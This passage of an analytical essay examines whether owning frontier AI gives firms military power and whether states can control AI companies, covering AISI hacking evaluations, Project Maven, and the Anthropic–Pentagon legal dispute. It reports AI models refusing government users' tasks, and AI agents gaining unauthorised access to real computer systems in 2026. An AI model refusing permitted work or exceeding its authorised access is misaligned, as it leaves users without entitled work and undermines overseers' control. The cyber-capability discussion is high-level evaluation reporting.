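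Rival states probably gain the most military power. They have soldiers, intelligence agencies and far more chips than any armed group, so they can use a capable model on a large scale. Armed forces often take years to reorganise around a new technology, and for most of that time it will matter little whether their model is six months old. A state that cannot afford to build its own frontier model also gets a model that no foreign company can switch off, a guarantee Ukraine did not have with Starlink. But it still needs chips, so it may only trade dependence on an AI company for dependence on the governments that control chip exports.

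A lag of months between states would matter much more if AI started to speed up its own development. Epoch AI notes that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to do AI research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. A rival that still reached each new capability six months after the leader might then have much less capable models than the leader at any given time.

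## Does owning an advanced AI model give a firm military power?

A lead of a few months in AI has military value only if someone can use the better model to do something an enemy cannot prevent. A firm needs little besides the model and some computers to break into a computer network. It also needs secret data to choose targets for an air force, and it needs factories and something like an army to fight with autonomous weapons.

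### Breaking into networks

AISI tests hacking ability by building simulated company networks and telling a model to take them over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such network, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance.

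AISI also measures how long hacking tasks can be, in human working time, before models' success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, although AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months preparing a harder network, Zero Energy, with many of the protections a careful company would use and no deliberately planted way in. The model started without a password and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in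 every run they completed. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra won all 11. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row, so the true rate on this network is probably high.

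Real networks could be harder to break into than the test network. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security team was watching. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services from the start. Still, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but said the test did not show they could evade a capable security team.

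OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", in September. A model earns that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

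OpenAI was judging its own product, but outside tests support its assessment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on the easiest attacks tested against real, current software and hardware rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. In 2026 agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems outside the companies.

A large firm could afford thousands of attacks at $168 each, but breaking into a network does not by itself give the attacker a military advantage. The attacker also has to know which machines matter, stay hidden and act at the right moment. The makers of Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, had detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant and reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. The worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced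 them. Russia knocked out thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in 2022 but still failed to take Kyiv.

### Choosing targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google worked on it until employees protested in 2018, and the data-software company Palantir took over. The project's main product, Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, staff check them, and the software suggests which aircraft or missile could strike them.

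*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. A firm could buy some of the satellite images, but not the intercepts or the military's own databases.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on American classified networks, and Palantir connected Claude to Maven. Language models let staff ask questions about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the armed forces and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, planning and cyber operations.

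Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on that helped other parts of Maven work together and did not itself recommend targets. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites the BBC's sources, who say that Claude and other language models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. Both accounts could be true, because a program that sorts the evidence influences which targets officers consider, even if another program draws up the list.

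US forces also reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to the Brennan Center. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had not talked to the Pentagon about Claude's use in specific operations. If so, Anthropic had no more say in the raid than the imaginary drone maker Norvik had in its customer's attack.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. They hit more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours (Stanley 2026).

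Claude's share of this improvement is unclear. An anonymous official cited by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition, but CSIS does not explain how this was measured. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024, so Maven was already very useful before Claude was added.

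Faster targeting can also spread mistakes faster. An American missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Defense One reports that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and that American intelligence apparently missed the change. It concludes that Maven let officers choose targets faster than they could check them. That is plausible, though an outdated database could have caused the same error without AI. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans always make the final decision to shoot.

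In October 2026 the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over contract terms (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). It had missed its own August deadline, probably because Claude was deeply integrated into Maven. Anthropic could make removing Claude inconvenient, but it could not deprive the Pentagon of Maven, the data or the officers who used them. The Pentagon also had agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for other models, and by September it was already deploying frontier models adapted for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

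### Building weapons

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding to. A frontier model could help engineers design one, but somebody still has to make the motors, sensors and explosives, and test the finished weapon. An army then needs people to transport, launch and repair the weapons, and rules about when to use them.

Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, sells drones, interceptors and surveillance towers, along with a program called Lattice that connects them. It often develops a product with investors' money and then looks for a military buyer, whereas traditional defence contractors usually wait for a government to specify a weapon and pay for its development. In January 2025 Anduril announced plans for a factory in Ohio costing nearly $1 billion, and that June it raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion.

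Anduril has used this approach to win work that once went to much larger companies. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose it and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build test versions of an uncrewed combat aircraft. But the Air Force still decides how many aircraft to buy and where they fly.

A leading AI company could afford to make weapons, as Anduril does. The $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 was more than three times Anduril's 2025 valuation. But the company would have trouble finding a use for the weapons, because American law bars people from flying an armed drone without specific federal permission and requires a licence to export one. Anduril has no large civilian market, so it depends on governments more than AI developers do.

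Palantir has civilian customers, but governments provided about 55% of its $2.87 billion revenue in 2024. Some of its early money came from In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA helped set up. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that allows it to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years but does not oblige it to spend that amount.

The Pentagon now depends on Palantir too. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line, and for 2027 it requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Replacing Palantir would probably be harder than replacing Claude, because Palantir's software connects the data, staff and weapons.

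Some critics, including the political theorist Elke Schwarz in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling*, argue that private finance now shapes what armed forces want. Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail, so they need a few companies to grow enormously within several years. A weapons start-up can grow that fast only if governments buy more and make purchasing decisions sooner. Its investors therefore have a reason to lobby for looser purchasing rules and to portray war as an urgent problem that software can solve.

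Palantir has changed how the Army buys. It sued in 2016, and a federal court ruled that the Army had not properly considered commercial products before seeking a custom-built intelligence system. Palantir later won work on that system. Schwarz's critics could reply that the lawsuit saved the Army from paying for something worse, and that older contractors also lobby. Her argument is strongest where a company builds a weapon before anyone has asked for it, because officials may then choose from what investors expected to sell. But this influence over what an army owns doesn't give investors authority to order an attack.

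### Is AI more like electricity or a weapon?

Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a particular weapon. Electricity changed war by powering radios, radar and factories. AI could likewise direct machines, interpret large amounts of information and help commanders make decisions.

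If civilian companies develop most of the useful technology, Horowitz expects it to spread quickly, giving the first army to adopt it only a short lead. If the important uses are purely military and hard to copy, the lead could last longer. Either way, organisation would still matter, as his adoption-capacity theory holds. Several countries had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1940, but Germany combined them most effectively in its attack on France.

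Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most from such a technology by spreading it through many industries, even if another country invented it or leads in making it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States became the stronger economy because it adopted machine tools and standardised parts more widely and trained many ordinary mechanical engineers to use them.

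That theory is about economic power over decades, so it may not predict who would win a war next year. Ding and Allan Dafoe extended it to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity's military effects came slowly, through many different uses, and favoured countries with a broad industrial base. If AI follows that pattern, the firm that owns the best model will be like a successful maker of generators, selling to rich customers without gaining military power of its own.

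Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues by contrast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems will automate AI research, become far more capable than people, and then do decades of military research in a few years. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years defeated a large Iraqi army with few losses. A country that gained such a lead over its rivals in two or three years could win before they could copy its technology.

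An AI that could design the weapons, plan the reorganisation and operate the machines might save much of the time that armies need to adapt. Electricity could not help with its own adoption in this way, so the possibility is a serious challenge to Horowitz and Ding. The AI would still need metal, energy, factories and realistic tests, and nobody knows how much faster it could provide them.

The best evidence would come from a war between two otherwise similar armies, one with the newest model and the other with an older model and better training. Iran is a poor test because the United States had far more aircraft, missiles and satellites before it had Claude. Researchers could also measure how long an AI-designed weapon takes to reach troops in large numbers. If that time fell from years to months without a large increase in engineers and factories, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look much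 more likely. It would also look much more likely if new models repeatedly succeeded against military networks with skilled defenders, where older models had failed.

At present, military targeting fits Horowitz's account better. Maven had existed for almost nine years when the war with Iran began, and the Pentagon had spent much of that time connecting data and training staff. Hitting targets quickly had not settled the conflict by October, when Claude was still supporting operations against Iran, according to the BBC's sources. Hacking fits less well, because GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, while Sol's successor did every time. On some military tasks, a model one generation behind could fail completely.

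### What could a firm do alone?

A firm with the best model could probably do serious damage to a state's computer networks, especially civilian ones. Criminals have already done so without frontier AI. In 2022 the ransomware gang Conti disrupted Costa Rica's tax and customs systems so badly that the president declared a national emergency, although the government did not pay the ransom. Unlike Conti, which could hide its members, a large AI company has known executives, offices and data centres, and it could not stop police from entering its buildings.

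A firm that owns an advanced AI model might be able to blackmail a weak state that had no power over the countries where the firm kept its staff and computers. Blackmailing the United States or China would be much harder, because they have skilled defenders and could obtain strong models from the firm's competitors. The firm's lead might also be short, since the NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

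A firm could achieve much more by working for a state. The state would supply the intelligence, the legal permission and the forces to exploit a successful attack, while the firm would supply skills that the state lacked. A small country with a capable army but few programmers might gain the most. The firm could threaten to withdraw its help, but the threat would be strong only while the country had no other supplier.

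To fight a state's armed forces, a firm would need weapons and somewhere to keep them. A firm without soldiers could use the automated army that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines, but only after AI had transformed industrial production. Without that transformation, the firm would need years to build factories, buy explosives and test weapons, and the government would have plenty of time to notice.

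## Can a state take control of private AI when it wants to?

Noticing that an AI company was building an army would help a government only if it could then stop the company. A government might also want something smaller, such as the use of an AI model without the maker's conditions. The US government demanded this from Anthropic in early 2026 and punished the company when it refused. Thompson and Smith used the dispute to argue that no state will leave frontier AI under private control. The dispute is the best available test of their argument, but a limited one, because nobody tried to seize the company or its models.

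### Submit or be seized

Thompson starts from Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. He argues, in a passage quoted on Gruber's technology blog (2026), that international law ultimately depends on power, and that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He concludes that a company owning something as powerful as a nuclear weapon would limit what the United States could do in the same way, so the government would have good reason to destroy the company.

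Smith argues in Noahpinion that a government can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia could defeat it. A private owner of one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop him from destroying a city of his choice. Smith thinks the chief executive of a company that built an obedient superintelligence would in effect rule the world, and that several such companies would rule it as warlords. He concludes that AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it, and he recommends submitting.

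The shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No state can tolerate a private actor whose force rivals its own.
2. Frontier AI will give its owner such force.
3. A company that decides how its models may be used is the owner of that force.
4. Therefore the state will make the company submit, or will seize or destroy it.

States have tolerated private force for long periods when it was useful to them. Parliament began supervising the East India Company in 1773 but didn't take over its army until 1858. The first premise, that states won't tolerate private force, is more plausible for force that could defeat the state at home, which the Company's army in India never could. But the premise is only about what a state wants, and concluding that a state will take control of private AI also requires showing that it would succeed.

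The second premise is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends on how many companies reach the frontier at about the same time. A government that can buy a similar model from a competitor does not depend on any one developer. To gain power over that government, Smith's warlords would have to act together, or one of them would need a long lead over the others.

The third premise is the weakest. A company that forbids a customer to use its model for surveillance does not gain the power to spy on anyone. At most it gains a veto, as the imaginary drone maker Norvik had when its software ran on its own servers. Thompson could reply that a company used to setting conditions on a useful tool will expect to set them on a decisive weapon. That is a reason for a government to object early, but it does not make the tool a weapon now.

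### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, partly agrees. In the essay that Smith quotes, he says it doesn't sound right for private companies to limit how the military uses technology, and that the military probably should not agree to such terms. But two administrations had agreed to them. He thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. By also threatening the rest of Anthropic's business, he argues, the government signaled to every investor that private property lasts only until officials want it for national security.

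Smith answers that the monopoly of force matters more than law, norms or property. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, predicted more bluntly that companies that take people's office jobs and also refuse to help the military will be nationalised. Gruber reports that the journalist Nilay Patel called Thompson's position a case for fascism, but Gruber himself saw it as a case against rule by corporations. He also pointed out that Congress was missing from the affair.

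I think his remark about Congress is the most useful, because Thompson and Smith mostly treat the state as a single actor. An elected president has a better claim than Amodei to decide how the armed forces fight. But that claim does not settle whether he may punish a supplier without legal authority, and American courts can stop him if he has none.

### How the quarrel began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what went wrong. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous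 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

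Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called the company in real time. An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to another contractor. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's court filings included press reports that the operation was the raid on Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation, but commanders would still not want to call a supplier for permission during a battle.

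At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as essential and contradict the risk label.

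Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell to the Pentagon and rent Anthropic much of its computing capacity, so Hegseth's order could have put Anthropic out of business if he had enforced it literally. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

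Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one. By May the Pentagon had arranged to run other companies' models on its classified networks.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress had provided a separate route of appeal for one of them. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC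 v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
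| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the notice fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to reply first | Yes, it had prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost 2–1 |

Lin held that an adversary under Section 3252 is someone who might secretly sabotage a system, and that a company arguing openly over a contract does not qualify. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. Anthropic therefore did not even have Norvik's veto, since it had only a contractual promise that it could not enforce by technical means.

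The government fell back on the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it, and that any supplier's AI carries the same risk. Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having criticised the Pentagon publicly, which the First Amendment protects. Michael's friendly email and the threat to declare Claude essential made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had also not explained, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. Government lawyers conceded that no law allowed his ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

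Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic as a supplier by ordinary means. Joel Thayer, who had supported the government in the Washington case, still objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depends largely on the words "otherwise manipulate" in a 2018 law. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this training manipulates how the product works, and that the company's motives are irrelevant under the law. RedState reports that he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon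 could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

The appeals court relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. Lin's ruling describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Such refusals are a drawback in a weapon, but they are weak evidence of how a version that Anthropic had adapted for national security would behave.

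Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading. The majority's reading is broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google if either company got into a dispute with the Pentagon.

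On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, when the court had not yet announced whether it would rehear the case, Morse predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the ban on using Claude in Pentagon work as binding in the meantime.

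### What the government gained

The government removed Anthropic from military work, found suppliers that accepted its terms, and won a ruling that lets it exclude an American company for the way it trains a model. Other developers now know that they may also be excluded if they refuse the government's terms.

The government did not get Claude without the two limits, and replacing Claude took more than seven months. Officials also kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company discussed its Mythos model with senior White House staff. According to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos. If the government considered Anthropic dangerous, it would have had little reason to do this unless it needed the model badly enough to take the risk.

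Anthropic also survived. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, but it earned over $33 billion in the first nine months of that year. Its record share sale in November suggests that Ball was too pessimistic about investors, at least in the short run.

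Lin's injunction probably helped Anthropic. Before she issued it, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner had switched to another model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic could have survived losing its government customers, but it might not have survived losing Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Hegseth's order would have required those companies to stop doing business with Anthropic if they wanted to keep working for the military.

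Thompson was therefore right that the government would not accept a supplier's conditions, but wrong that it had to either make Anthropic submit or destroy it. The government bought from Anthropic's competitors instead. We can't tell from this episode what would happen if only one company had a model the government needed, or if Congress backed the president.

### Making a company supply its model

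The Defense Production Act, the other law Hegseth threatened to use, dates from the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. In 2020, the first Trump administration used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. The government could probably use the Act to get computing capacity ahead of commercial customers, or more copies of a model that a company already sells.

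A model without safety limits is a harder case. The rules for these priority orders let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never supplied Claude for autonomous killing. The government could answer that it wanted the same product under a contract with one clause deleted. If Claude's training also had to change, Anthropic's engineers would have to do new work, and no court has decided whether the Act lets the government require that.

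Apple faced a similar demand in 2016, under a different law, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to open the phone. As with Anthropic, the government found another supplier before the courts decided how far it could compel the first.

The government can also use the Defense Production Act to collect information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used it to require developers to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

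### Contracts, licences and promises

Contract terms are the simplest way for a government to control private AI, because it can choose to buy only from companies that accept them. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause seems to have worked with every company except Anthropic. But a contract binds only companies that want the business, and it cannot guarantee how a model behaves. If a model's training makes it refuse an order, the developer has broken its promise and the mission may fail. The Pentagon therefore still has to test models thoroughly, even after a developer has signed.

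A licensing law would apply even to companies that do not sell to the government. Congress already requires licences to launch rockets and enrich uranium, and it could require one to train a frontier model. Officials could inspect a company's work or stop a training run, and they could find unlicensed projects by tracking chips and electricity use. Congress had passed no such law by the autumn of 2026. Licensing also gives a regulator more power to stop a company than to make it build something, and the regulator cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

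Export rules are a partial substitute for direct control. They can limit where a model is sent, but they don't give the government control over its use at home. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

The White House relied on a voluntary promise instead. On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

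The accord may still matter, because a company that broke it would give Congress a reason to legislate and might anger a president who has other ways to punish the company. Officials could also learn of problems earlier under the accord. But the companies keep control of their models, and it seems odd for the administration to rely on a promise from a company it calls a supply-chain risk.

### Nationalisation

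The United States has taken over companies before. It ran the railways from December 1917 until 1920. In 1944 the government seized the Chicago offices of the retailer Montgomery Ward during a labour dispute, and two soldiers carried the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, out of the building. An AI company has no better means of resisting soldiers than Avery had.

US presidents need legal authority to take control of private AI. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress. The government gave the mills back. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI developers, and in a real emergency it might do so quickly.

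The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion when it listed its shares, almost twice what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2024. The government could take only the AI business, or pay with bonds, and the threat of a takeover might lower the market price. Even so, buying several leading developers would be one of the largest purchases in history.

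After a takeover, the government would own the company's data centres and finished models, which it could use immediately. To build the next model, it would also need the staff. It could keep their salaries high and leave the managers in place, but it could not lawfully force anyone to stay. Many could join a competitor, start a new company or move abroad. A takeover would therefore work better for a government that mainly wanted an existing model than for one that wanted to stay ahead for years.

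This applies mainly to the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters and much of their equipment. Britain could take over Google DeepMind's London offices, but not its American parent company or the chips that company keeps outside Britain. Most governments can ban a foreign model or fine its owner, but they can't make the owner hand it over.

### How China directs its companies

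China's government faces fewer legal obstacles to taking control of private companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later, officials stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before it was due to raise about $34 billion. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. Neither company fought these decisions in court, and Ma later gave up control of Ant.

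The Chinese government can also act before a dispute starts. Large private companies have Communist Party committees. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Since August 2023, developers of AI services that can influence public opinion have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering the services to the public.

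These powers let the Chinese government do with a phone call what took the Pentagon months and two lawsuits. But using them in the campaign against internet companies helped wipe more than $1 trillion off the companies' market value and discouraged private investment. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met Ma and other business leaders, which many observers took as a sign that he wanted their help again. DeepSeek, whose success had just drawn worldwide attention, grew out of its founder's hedge fund rather than a state plan.

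Official guidance can also delay a company's work without guaranteeing the result the state wants. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed, the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the model came out late. Beijing may have accepted the delay to help build an independent chip industry.

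### Competence and control

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl describe the governor's dilemma in *Competence versus Control* (2020). A government that lacks a skill hires or enlists someone who has it. The more skilled that helper is, the harder it is for officials to judge the work or find a replacement, so the helper gains power over them. Officials can add rules, inspections and punishments, but these may prevent the helper from developing or using the skill they wanted.

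The Pentagon avoided much of this loss because several companies had similar models. If the best replacement is six months behind, excluding the company with the best model sets the armed forces back roughly six months, and they also have to change software. That is tolerable for most military tasks, though hacking may be an exception.

Having several suppliers only partly solves the problem, because competitors may agree with one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their companies took the Pentagon's business. If every leading developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, Hegseth could not have replaced the company within a year, so the government's position depended on competition as well as on its own power.

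Rising costs could weaken that position by driving companies out of the market. AI that speeds up its own development could also weaken it, if it lets one company pull far ahead. Thompson and Smith expect the state to seize control when AI becomes powerful enough to threaten it. By then, however, officials might depend so heavily on one company's staff and models that seizing the company would seriously harm the state. A government that wanted control would do better to act earlier, by keeping several suppliers in business and learning to test their models itself.

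## Who would hold power if advanced AI stayed private, became a state project or spread widely?

A government that took over frontier AI would no longer have to fear a company strong enough to defy it. But whoever led that government would then control the most powerful AI in the country, which might endanger citizens more than a powerful company would.

Advanced AI could stay with a few private firms, or a government could gather it into one national project. Several allied governments could run a project with companies, or developers could release their best models as open weights. The table compares who would decide how to use the models and how many independent developers would remain.

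| Arrangement | Who decides on use | Independent frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A few private firms | Company heads set the terms, and customers choose tasks within them | Several, but fewer if rising costs drive some out |
| One national project | The head of state and officials | One in that country |
| An allied partnership | Member governments and companies, by negotiation | One in the whole alliance |
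| Wide release of open weights | Anyone with enough chips | Only those who can afford to train new models |

It is harder to predict how easily insiders could seize control under each arrangement, how well it would prevent theft and misuse, and how much it would push rivals to race.

### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work. The Commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' supplies its highest priority. It did not ask the government to build the models itself. Three months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The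 Manhattan Project Mindset*).

Aschenbrenner had already forecast a more centralised project in *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028, once officials saw that AI far beyond human ability was close. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, from Faster, Please!, summarises his scenario as a voluntary consortium of AI developers and cloud companies under government direction. Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could protect the technology from foreign spies, and that control by a military chain of command under constitutional checks was safer than control by a chief executive.

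Even if joining a government AI project were voluntary, companies might have little choice. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

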